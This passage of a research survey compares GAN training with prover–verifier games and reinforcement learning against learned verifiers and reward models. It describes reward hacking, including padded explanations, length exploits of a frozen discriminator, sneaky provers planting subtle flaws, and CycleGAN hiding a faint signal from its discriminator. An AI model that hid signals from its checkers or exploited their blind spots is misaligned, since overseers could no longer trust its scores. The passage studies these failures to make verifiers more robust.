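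The discriminator did not detect the hidden signal, and the reconstruction loss rewarded it. G also adapted to make the signal easier to hide, so that as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph.

Something similar could happen between a helpful prover and a verifier, because both do better when correct solutions get high scores. A mark that appeared only in correct solutions would help both of them without making the reasoning easier to check. The sneaky prover provides some protection, since it can earn more reward by copying the mark, but it has to find the mark first.

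### Faint errors at high frequencies

Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. GAN images often have the wrong amount of high-frequency content, and one explanation was that discriminators could not detect the error. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested this by removing the generator. They adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's gradients, and compared the results with ten target images.

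When the targets had equally strong patterns at low and high frequencies, the discriminator's gradients corrected both at about the same rate. The remaining errors were at frequencies where the signal was weak. High frequencies are usually weak in photographs, so fine detail itself can seem to be the difficulty. CycleGAN's hidden signal was both fine and faint, and its faintness may be why the discriminator didn't detect it.

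The discriminator was probably a larger part of the problem than the generator. When Schwarz and colleagues trained generators with a loss that gave proper weight to faint frequencies, most learned to remove the artifacts. They also gave StyleGAN2 a second discriminator that judged only the strength of each frequency. To measure the remaining artifacts, they trained a simple classifier to tell real images from generated ones by their high-frequency content alone. An accuracy of 50 per cent would be no better than chance.

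| Images | Classifier accuracy, original | Classifier accuracy, with second discriminator | FID, original | FID, with second discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |

The extra discriminator reduced the errors it was designed to catch, but FID got worse on all three datasets. On faces, where the images were best to begin with, it made little difference to either measure.

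### Provers and fixed verifiers with known faults

A sneaky prover is rewarded only when its solution is wrong, so it just needs an error that the verifier misses. This requirement plays the same role as CycleGAN's reconstruction loss. If a prover is rewarded only for the verifier's score, a missed error gives it no advantage over a correct solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple case in which a language model must replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the last replacement. An answer that gets only the last replacement right earns the same reward as a fully correct one.

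In practice, the distinction between missed and rewarded errors is not always clear. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* when they trained models against fixed verifiers with known faults. The models had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features decided each one. The true reward combined precision, the share of the named features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation named. They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each faulty verifier, while the program scored every output without influencing the training.

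One of the faulty verifiers checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision. By the end of training, the average score it gave on new cases was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached 0.871 on average. The model trained against the faulty verifier had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. If three features decide a case and the explanation names those three and five others, the verifier gives full marks, but precision is only 3/8 and the true reward is about 0.55.

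If an explanation already names the right features, adding another leaves the score unchanged, so the verifier neither penalizes nor rewards the padding. But a model that isn't sure which features matter can raise its expected score by naming more of them, so training then rewards padding.

Other faults had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, allow or block, soon gave every output full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Another verifier used an outdated policy with one rule missing. Its scores were often too low, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Models trained against it ended with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which kind of damage a verifier would do from how often it ranked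 the worse of two explanations higher, whether it tended to score too high or too low, and how often its rewards were all the same in a short trial.

The team then repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The verifier that missed padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, though in three of them the drop was within two standard errors of zero. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the team couldn't explain the difference.

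### A frozen discriminator and one that keeps learning

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) allows a direct comparison between a fixed judge and one that keeps learning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) using only the text of its answers. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a single score. It learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, using the same kind of pairwise comparison as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier. The student writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from their scores through reinforcement learning.

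Both models first go through a warm-up, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers by ordinary fine-tuning and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, no better than the 49.2 it got from fine-tuning alone. With full GAD it scored 50.8, against 51.7 for the teacher. GPT-4o gave these scores by comparing each answer with one of its own. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning left the student's average unchanged at 48.3, while GAD raised it to 50.0. People also preferred GAD's answers more often than not in almost every comparison.

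For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, and then stopped updating the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning against it, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test. This did not happen when the discriminator kept learning.

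The frozen discriminator had trained on answers of fairly ordinary length, so it had not learned to give a 1,300-token answer a low score. A discriminator that keeps training receives the long answers as soon as the student writes them, always as the worse answer in a pair. If length distinguishes them from the teacher's answers, the discriminator soon learns to give long answers lower scores. VARL's discriminator may have reduced hacking in *Right in the Right Way* by the same process.

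Chi and colleagues describe GAD as stable for thousands of steps. The run lasted about 2,400 steps, but a third were warm-up, so the adversarial training lasted about 1,600. That is still more than five times as long as the frozen discriminator lasted.

The students may still have exploited the discriminator to some extent. All five students trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers wrote longer answers than the teacher on the main test, averaging 372 to 439 tokens. The largest student's average rose from 322 tokens before training to 439 after. The extra length may have been useful, or it may have been a milder form of the same exploit that the discriminator did not correct. The published scores can't settle this, because the team chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length.

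### Iterative goodharting

GAD's discriminator classifies responses by origin, so its errors are not necessarily errors about correctness. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to testing whether provers exploit verifiers when they removed the helpful and sneaky roles from their game and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

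The prover already solved many of the problems when training began. In each round, the team trained it until its accuracy over the latest 80 steps fell below 0.2. The reward did not directly favor wrong solutions, so a fall this large means that the verifier scored some kinds of wrong solution higher than correct ones. The team then collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from all the saved versions of the prover and added them to the training data for the next verifier.

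In later rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse. This held for verifiers from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size up to the same size, although verifiers of one size lost some of their resistance again. Some verifiers eventually lasted the full 8,000 steps without a collapse. Retraining a correctness verifier on a prover's exploits therefore seems to make that kind of exploit harder to find, as it does for a discriminator.

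But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked the same verifiers with other provers, trained on the role-based rewards SRC and CGC, the verifiers' resistance increased over the rounds in only some cases. People were also no better at judging solutions from later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A verifier can become harder to exploit without the prover's solutions becoming easier for people to check.

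### Searching for exploits

In iterative goodharting, the verifier learns only from the exploits that an ordinary prover happens to find. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate model to look for them. Their method, Adv-RM, is for reward models that score general answers, where there is no answer key to identify a bad answer with a high score. It uses a second reward model instead. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the second one, the attacking model earns

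R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. The team tried values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 2 on the first model and −1 on the second earns 12. An answer that scores 2 on both earns −18.

The search worked on three leading reward models. In samples of about 50 pairs for each, human judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases. The weaknesses differed between models, and attacks on one mostly failed on the others.

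To repair a reward model, the team added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained it from scratch. Adding more pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversarial answers were too similar to one another. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Language models trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a test with a simulated true reward, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delaying exploitation.

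The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it also systematically misses errors the two reward models share. If both models overrate the same bad answer, the attacking model gets a very low reward for writing it, as in the example that earns −18, so the search moves away from such answers. An answer key avoids this problem for wrong final answers, but not for faulty arguments that reach the right one.

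### Is a moving judge safer?

These experiments all suggest that retraining a judge on outputs it has misjudged helps. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives an idea of how much, using an automated search that changed programs to raise a verifier's score. At each of 250 steps, the search tried 16 changes and kept the one that scored highest. Against a frozen learned verifier, it stopped making progress after about 15 steps, with a true score of 0.178. Against a verifier corrected in every round, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising at the end. The same search reached 0.869 against a sound verifier, so correction closed only about a sixth of the gap.

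Correction also seems to have diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of training a reward model and then training a language model against it. It reports that exploitation of the reward model shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The most robust choice was to restart the language model from its original weights each round, as Kirchner and colleagues do with their prover.

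A discriminator that keeps training can become worse at detecting faults it used to catch. GAD trains its discriminator only on the student's latest answers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) points out that an old fault can therefore drop out of the training data while the student can still produce it. For example, a student might switch from inventing facts to refusing to answer. The discriminator then trains mostly on refusals and sees very few invented facts, so the student may be able to go back to inventing them.

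In Ma and colleagues' experiments with this kind of training, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times, meaning it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. When they replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a replay buffer, this happened only once, and the students' results improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier already has some protection of this kind, because its training data includes solutions from earlier rounds.

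When a verifier is updated during training, the data it learns from also matters. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a correctness verifier at every step of a language model's training. A rule-based checker selects the correct examples from the model's own solutions. This checker misses many correct solutions, but 96 per cent of those it accepted in a test were correct. A second language model creates the incorrect examples by rewriting correct solutions so that they end in a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues report less exploitation and a gain of 0.54 per cent in average accuracy for a small model. However, if the model being trained finds a wrong solution that scores well, that solution never enters the verifier's training data as an incorrect example. The verifier can learn to reject it only if the rewritten solutions happen to include something similar.

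A verifier that is updated during training is therefore safer than a fixed one against exploits that recur, provided that the training data labels them as wrong and keeps them long enough. Updating gives no assurance about exploits that haven't yet appeared. If attacks stop succeeding, the verifier may have become sound, or the prover may have stopped searching where exploits remain, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

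### Gradients and sampling

Because a generator learns from gradients, it can find a discriminator's weaknesses more directly than a prover can find a verifier's. An experiment by Chu and colleagues illustrates the power of gradients. They used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of an arbitrary map until G turned it into an aerial photograph of their choice, so they didn't have to guess which changes would work. The altered map looked the same as the original.

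A prover depends much more on luck than a generator does. Suppose a trick appears by chance in one solution in 10,000. A batch of 1,000 solutions has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it, and a batch of 10,000 has only a 63 per cent chance. Telling the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw improves the odds, because more of its solutions are then attempts at an exploit.

Some exploits are much easier to find by sampling than others. Sampled answers already vary in length, so if slightly longer ones score slightly higher, reinforcement learning can increase length a little at every step. This may be why the student in the GAD experiment exploited the frozen discriminator through length, and why it took only 300 steps. A trick that works only when all its parts are present is harder to find, because the prover gets no reward for partial versions.

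Sampling therefore makes a verifier's weaknesses harder to find but doesn't remove them. Someone with access to the verifier's weights could use gradients to search for text that it misjudges, and a different prover might write such text by chance. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete" and say a fuller evaluation would include attacks with and without access to the weights. A verifier lasting 8,000 steps shows only that one kind of prover failed to find a successful exploit in that time.

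## Does collapse onto a few outputs matter when one good proof is enough?

In mode collapse, a generator turns most of its random inputs into a few kinds of output, even when the training data is varied. This is a serious failure for a GAN, because the generator is supposed to reproduce a whole distribution. A prover only has to convince a verifier, so the harm from collapse depends on which prover collapses. Language models can also lose variety for reasons unrelated to an opponent.

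### Why generators collapse

If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's best response is to produce only the image that the discriminator scores highest. For this reason, *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each generator update in ordinary GAN training as a partial collapse towards a point. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves on to another.

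*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) traces collapse to the discriminator scoring each image separately. When the generator's images start to look alike, the gradients for all of them point in similar directions, and nothing in them pushes the images apart. Once the images are identical, the discriminator can learn to reject them, but its gradient then moves all the copies together.

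Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. The discriminator converts each image into several rows of numbers and measures the distance d between each row and the matching row for every other image. It turns each distance into a closeness of e^(−d), adds up the closeness values for each row and appends the totals to the image's features. If there are four other images, the total is about 3.6 when each is at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.03 when each is at a distance of 5. The discriminator still gives one score per image, but a high total now suggests a collapsed generator, so the generator can improve its scores by making its images more varied. People could tell handwritten digits generated with this method from real ones in only 52.4 per cent of 2,000 votes, though this tests realism more than variety.

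Metz and colleagues changed the generator's training instead. Before each generator update, they simulate K further discriminator updates and score the generator against the result. They also calculate how a change in the generator would have altered those simulated updates. A generator that concentrates on one image scores badly because the simulated discriminator has already learned to reject that image. Training the discriminator for K extra steps leaves out the second calculation, so the generator is still updated as if the discriminator were fixed.

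They tested unrolling on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many the generator produced:

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten steps of unrolling helped in both cases, but doubling the size of the discriminator helped the smaller one more than unrolling did.

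Unrolling seems a poor fit for provers. It makes the generator anticipate the discriminator's response, like the leader in a Stackelberg game. A prover that leads has a reason to send worthless messages, as in the erasure channel game. If developers use unrolling, it would make more sense for the verifier to anticipate the prover.

### How few outputs can satisfy a discriminator?

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical explanation for the effect of discriminator size. It shows that a generator can win the game while its distribution remains far from the real one. For example, a generator might produce only images from a fixed list, drawn at random from the real distribution. For any one discriminator, the average score over a long list is close to the average over all real images, just as a poll of a few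 thousand people comes close to the national average. A discriminator with a limited number of parameters can compute only a limited number of meaningfully different functions, so a single list of moderate length can give an average close to the real one for all of them.

Against a discriminator of size n, a generator can bring the training objective within ε of its best value by producing only images from a fixed list, with a length on the order of n log n / ε². That length depends on the discriminator and hardly at all on how many kinds of real image exist. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator reproduces the data relies on an unlimited discriminator, which could easily reject the list because almost every real image is missing from it.

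The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training leads to one. To test whether it does, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. They generated batches of s images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and looked at those pairs for near-duplicates. If about half the batches contain a near-duplicate, the generator probably makes around s² different images.

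A batch of 20 images contains 190 pairs. If the generator makes N equally common kinds of image, any given pair matches with probability 1/N, and the chance of at least one match in the batch reaches one half when N is about 280. The s² rule, where s is the batch size, gives 400, so both estimates are a few hundred.

The estimate can be badly wrong if some images are much more common than others. Suppose one image makes up 10 per cent of the output and the rest never repeat. A batch of 20 then has a 61 per cent chance of containing that image at least twice, even though the generator makes a huge number of others. Arora and Zhang accept this error because such an uneven generator has also failed.

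Two of the GANs tested on celebrity faces produced duplicates in half of all batches of about 400, which suggests at most 160,000 different faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus in the training set. A third GAN produced duplicates that often only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. For a GAN trained with class labels on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the batch size was 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars or frogs, which suggests about 2,500 different cars and as many frogs. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the usual check for memorisation would not have revealed the problem. In a rough first test, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off.

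### Helpful provers and sneaky provers

Completeness requires one correct solution for each problem that the verifier accepts as correct. A helpful prover that lays out every calculation the same way loses nothing by this standard, and the uniform layout may make its work easier to check. But collapse does matter if the prover keeps trying the same failed approach to a problem.

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, reports results for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step exactly. The model proved 38 of 244 theorems with 16 attempts per theorem, 42 with 32 attempts, and no more with 64. If each attempt at a theorem had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, going from 32 attempts to 64 would raise the chance of proving it from 81 to 96 per cent, so the extra attempts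 were probably repeating the same failures.

Burton then gave the model a different opening for each attempt, such as a particular Lean command. It proved 55 theorems with 16 attempts and 60 with 64. Rewording the instructions left the total at 38 and adding irrelevant comments lowered it to 25, so the benefit came from changing the structure of the proof. Other models could already prove most of the additional theorems. Burton blames reinforcement learning for the collapse, but the model proved no theorems before reinforcement learning, so there was no earlier variety to compare with.

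Low variety is a more serious problem for a sneaky prover, because the verifier trains on its wrong solutions. Suppose a verifier overlooks ten kinds of faulty step. If the sneaky prover writes 1,000 wrong solutions that all use the same kind, the next verifier learns to reject that kind but may still overlook the other nine. If the prover writes 100 solutions of each kind, the next verifier has examples of all ten. Repetition also makes a low false positive rate less informative, since the rate may reflect how the verifier handles only one kind of faulty step.

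A frozen verifier gives the sneaky prover the same incentive that a fixed discriminator gives a generator. For each problem, the prover does best by writing only the wrong solution that scores highest. Kirchner and colleagues reduce the damage by keeping solutions from earlier rounds and restarting the prover from its original weights, which should restore much of its variety at the start of each round.

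No one seems to have published a measurement of how many different tricks a sneaky prover uses, in either Kirchner and colleagues' game or Kim and Lee's version. The closest evidence is Bukharin and colleagues' suspicion that their adversarial answers were too similar for adding more of them to help repair a reward model.

A birthday test could supply the missing number. Researchers would take batches of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts and look for two with the same error. They would need a rule for deciding when two errors are the same, which is harder than deciding whether two faces match. A few common errors would probably account for most of the matches.

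Minibatch discrimination does not carry over directly, because a verifier that lowered a solution's score for resembling others in the batch would mark down correct proofs for being common. Developers could instead subtract a similarity penalty from the sneaky prover's reward and leave the verifier's scores unchanged.

### Losing variety against a correct verifier

GAN collapse comes from the interaction between two networks that keep changing. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found that a language model can lose variety when its verifier is a fixed program that makes no mistakes. Their benchmark, ModeBench, consists of problems with several right answers, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. The program reports whether an answer is correct and which of the possible solutions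 it is. They measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ:

variety = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is the share of correct answers that use a particular solution. Two solutions used equally often give 0.5, while a 90/10 split gives 0.18.

Training a three-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on five kinds of problem reduced the variety of its answers in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it solved only 22 in more than one way. Much stronger models also have little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem.

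d'Aliberti and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop. A correct solution that is slightly more common at the start appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still. A rare solution eventually stops appearing, and training can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it.

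GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked a different question. If training worked perfectly, would the resulting model be varied at all? For the usual objective, reward minus β times the KL penalty, the best possible model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

p_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and R is the reward. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for both. An answer that was 15 times as likely as another at the start is therefore still 15 times as likely at the end, whatever the value of β.

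If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β turns that difference into a large gap in probability. With β = 0.001, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-rewarded one ends up e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other. A prover–verifier game is probably closer to this case, because a learned verifier rarely gives two correct proofs exactly the same score. Training then strongly pushes the prover toward whichever proof the verifier scores slightly higher.

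GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by rewarding a model for writing either "1" or "2". With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended with a single answer. Most of these settled on "1", which the model had favoured from the start, but apparently not all. The formula preserves the original proportions, so it can't explain a run that ends on "2", but the feedback loop can, because chance may give the less common answer an early lead. Both the objective and the training process therefore seem to contribute to the loss of variety.

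A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard against collapse than it may appear. Under the formula above, every answer keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be one in e^100, which is too small for the answer ever to be sampled. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns judges of individual reasoning steps, offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, but the proof shows only that every probability stays above zero.

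GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the rewards of correct answers to cancel out the reference model's preferences. A rare correct answer gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the most common correct answer was under the reference model. If it was 15 times likelier and β = 0.01, the bonus is only about 0.027, but that is enough to make the two answers equally likely in the ideal result. In the experiment with "1" and "2", many runs with this adjustment wrote both answers almost equally often.

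d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save one example of each correct solution the model discovers and keep training on all of them equally. A solution found once then gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. For their smallest model, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by 90 per cent compared with one of the ordinary algorithms, and the effective number of solutions per problem was 1.9 times as high. The same method could preserve a sneaky prover's tricks, but ModeBench has a program that identifies each solution, and no such program exists for tricks.

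In principle, a GAN has a built-in correction against collapse, which these methods have to add. The optimal discriminator's score for an image falls as the generator produces it more often, which also helps explain why VARL's stories stayed varied. A good verifier keeps giving a correct proof the same score however often the prover repeats it, because repetition doesn't make the proof less correct.

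### When both players gain from easy cases

The original GAN game is zero-sum, so the generator and discriminator can't both gain by making the discriminator's job easier. But if developers train a solver and a verifier together, both can gain by making the verifier's job easier, especially if one model does both jobs.

In *V₁*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to write programs and to score them in pairs. The solver earns 1 if its program passes every test. The verifier gives each program a score between 0 and 1, and earns more the closer the score is to the truth. The empty-solution loop arises because the verifier can earn the full reward by giving two blank programs a score of 0 each. The solver's reward doesn't favour blank programs, but the solver shares its weights with the verifier, so training can move it towards output that is easy to judge. Leaving out pairs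 with no correct program fixes this, but the verifier then gets no training from problems on which every attempt fails.

The verifier could also collect reward without distinguishing good programs from bad, by giving every program a score of 0.5. That score is never more than 0.5 away from the truth, so it would always earn at least half the maximum reward. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth. With both fixes, joint training produced a better solver than ordinary reinforcement learning, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three sets of programming problems.

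Kirchner and colleagues' game is partly protected from this kind of drift, because the prover and verifier have separate weights and a helpful prover can't earn a positive reward for a blank solution. The sneaky prover is less protected, since under the CGC reward an obviously wrong solution, which the verifier can easily reject, can earn more than a correct one.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), the drift happened on the verifier's side. The model responded to instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a list of words to avoid. It then answered yes or no to each item on a checklist, and its reward rose with the number of yeses. It could raise its reward either by writing better responses or by saying yes more readily. Without safeguards, training led to what Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse", and the model's score on an independent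 test of instruction-following fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 steps.

Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier did not cause this damage. After 200 steps the score was 73.8 per cent, almost exactly where it began. The collapse therefore seems to come from updating the verifier along with the prover, not just from using a weak verifier.

Dash and colleagues added two safeguards. They trained the model's judgements on examples with known labels and on some of its recent responses, labelled by repeated votes from the model itself. They also penalised yes votes on responses that had failed at least one checklist item. The best version reached 77.0 per cent after 100 steps. The same starting model reached 82.4 per cent after 200 steps when trained with a separate, fixed verifier, the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length. The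 safeguards appear to prevent the collapse, but the model still seems to be a less useful judge than a stronger, separate one.

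## Why do the two players cycle or diverge, and what steadies them?

Ordinary training reduces one network's loss on a fixed objective. In an adversarial game, each player's objective changes whenever the other player updates, so steps that would improve a network trained alone can make the two networks cycle or move further from equilibrium. Both outcomes can occur even in a game where each player controls a single number.

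### Two numbers that never settle

One player chooses x and wants the product xy to be as small as possible. The other chooses y and wants it to be as large as possible:

min over x, max over y: xy

The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0. When y is 0, the product is 0 whatever x is, so the first player can't gain by moving, and the same is true of the second player when x is 0.

Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size 0.1. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so each step gives

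new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

From x = 1 and y = 1, the first step leads to 0.9 and 1.1, and the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², rises from 2 to 2.02. Expanding the squares gives the same rate of growth everywhere:

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

The players spiral outwards, completing a lap about every 63 steps. After 100 steps, their squared distance from the centre is about 2.7 times its starting value.

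The spiral comes from overshooting. While y is positive, x keeps falling, even after it has passed 0. The negative x then makes y fall past 0 too. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With steps of 0.01, the squared distance grows by about 6 per cent per lap instead of 87 per cent.

GAN training usually alternates between the players. If x moves first and y then responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays the same at every step. Points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the players no longer diverge but keep circling indefinitely at roughly the same distance.

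### How a gradient penalty adds damping

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces a very small GAN, the Dirac-GAN, that behaves like the product game. Every real sample is the number 0, and the generator produces a single number, θ. The discriminator's raw score for an input is ψ times that input, so real samples score 0 and the generated one scores ψθ. The generator changes θ to raise ψθ, and the discriminator changes ψ to lower it.

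Near the equilibrium, where θ and ψ are both 0, the discriminator gives every input a probability of about one half, and this halves the slopes. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are approximately

new θ = θ + 0.05ψ

new ψ = ψ − 0.05θ

The Dirac-GAN is the product game with a smaller step, so it also spirals outwards or circles. When θ passes through 0, the generator matches the data perfectly, but the discriminator's slope is usually still nonzero, which pushes θ past 0.

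A gradient penalty pushes that slope toward zero. One version, R1, adds a term to the discriminator's loss proportional to the squared slope of its score at real samples, and another, R2, does the same at generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets their strength. Each discriminator step therefore also shrinks ψ slightly, which damps the cycling.

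The effect is easiest to calculate in the product game, with the penalty on y:

new y = y + 0.1x − 0.1γy

At γ = 0.2, y loses 2 per cent of its value at every step in addition to its usual change. The squared distance now shrinks by about 1 per cent per step on average, and after 100 steps it is roughly 0.37 of its starting value. At γ = 0.1 the damping balances the growth, and a weaker penalty only slows the spiral.

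The penalty's target slope also matters. WGAN-GP, a popular GAN method from 2017, pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1. A discriminator with a slope of 1 pushes the generator just as hard even when the generator's samples are perfect. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not always converge, even in the Dirac-GAN. They proved that R1 and R2, which pull the slope towards 0, make more general GANs converge if training starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof assumes, among other things, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly.

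### What a discriminator forgets

A discriminator that trains only on current samples can also forget earlier ones. Suppose the generator in the Dirac-GAN moves from 0.5 to −0.5. The discriminator first needs a negative slope to score 0.5 below the real sample. It then needs a positive slope to score −0.5 below the real sample, but that slope puts 0.5 back above it. The generator can then return to an output the discriminator already learned to reject.

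In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2017) trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs. When the discriminator trained only on the latest pictures, it could forget old artifacts, and the network brought them back. Every picture the network has made is artificial, so an old one is still a valid example of a fake for the discriminator. The team therefore stored earlier pictures in a buffer and drew half of each batch of generated pictures from it. After each step, they replaced some of the buffer's contents at random with new pictures. Without the buffer, obvious artifacts appeared around the corners of the eyes.

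A buffer of old samples steadies training in a different way from a gradient penalty, and in the product game it would make the spiral worse. A quarter of a lap ago, x had about the value that y has now, so including old values of x in y's update pushes y further from zero. The buffer helps only if the discriminator can learn to reject old and new samples at the same time. A straight-line score can't put both 0.5 and −0.5 below the real sample at 0, but a score of −x² can, because it gives both of them −0.25 and gives the real sample 0.

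### The 2025 GAN baseline

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!*, asked how many of the tricks that GANs had accumulated were still necessary with a better-behaved loss. Their discriminator compares a real image with a generated one and minimises

−log σ(D(real) − D(generated))

where D is the raw score and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the verifier's loss. The generator trains to raise its image's score relative to the real one's. The team added both R1 and R2.

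The pairwise loss doesn't prevent cycling by itself. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample always scores 0, so the loss depends only on ψθ and the players circle as they do with the original GAN loss. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the pairwise loss may fail to converge without a gradient penalty, but converges near an equilibrium with the R1 or R2 penalty. They chose this loss because it judges each generated image relative to a real one, which reduces mode collapse.

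On the stacked-digit images that Metz and colleagues used, which have 1,000 possible kinds, the generator produced all 1,000 when trained with the pairwise loss and both penalties. With the original loss and the same penalties, it produced 693. With only R1, training failed under either loss. R1 doesn't limit the discriminator's slope at generated images, which matters most early in training, when generated images look nothing like real ones.

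The final model, R3GAN, drops most of StyleGAN2's tricks and uses a more modern network design. On 256 by 256 face images it reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Much of the improvement in image quality came from the newer network, so the loss and penalties probably helped mainly by letting the team simplify training without losing stability.

### Restarting both models each round

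GAN players cycle partly because each update starts where the last one ended. Kirchner and colleagues instead restart the prover and the verifier every round and carry over only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier.

Restarting alone would not rule out cycles. Suppose a verifier misses two kinds of error, wrong additions and misread units. The first sneaky prover exploits wrong additions. If the next verifier trains only on that prover's solutions, it learns to check additions, so the second prover exploits misread units. A verifier trained only on the second prover's solutions may then stop checking additions, and wrong additions work again. If the verifier instead trains on solutions from both provers, it has to catch both kinds of error to reduce its loss.

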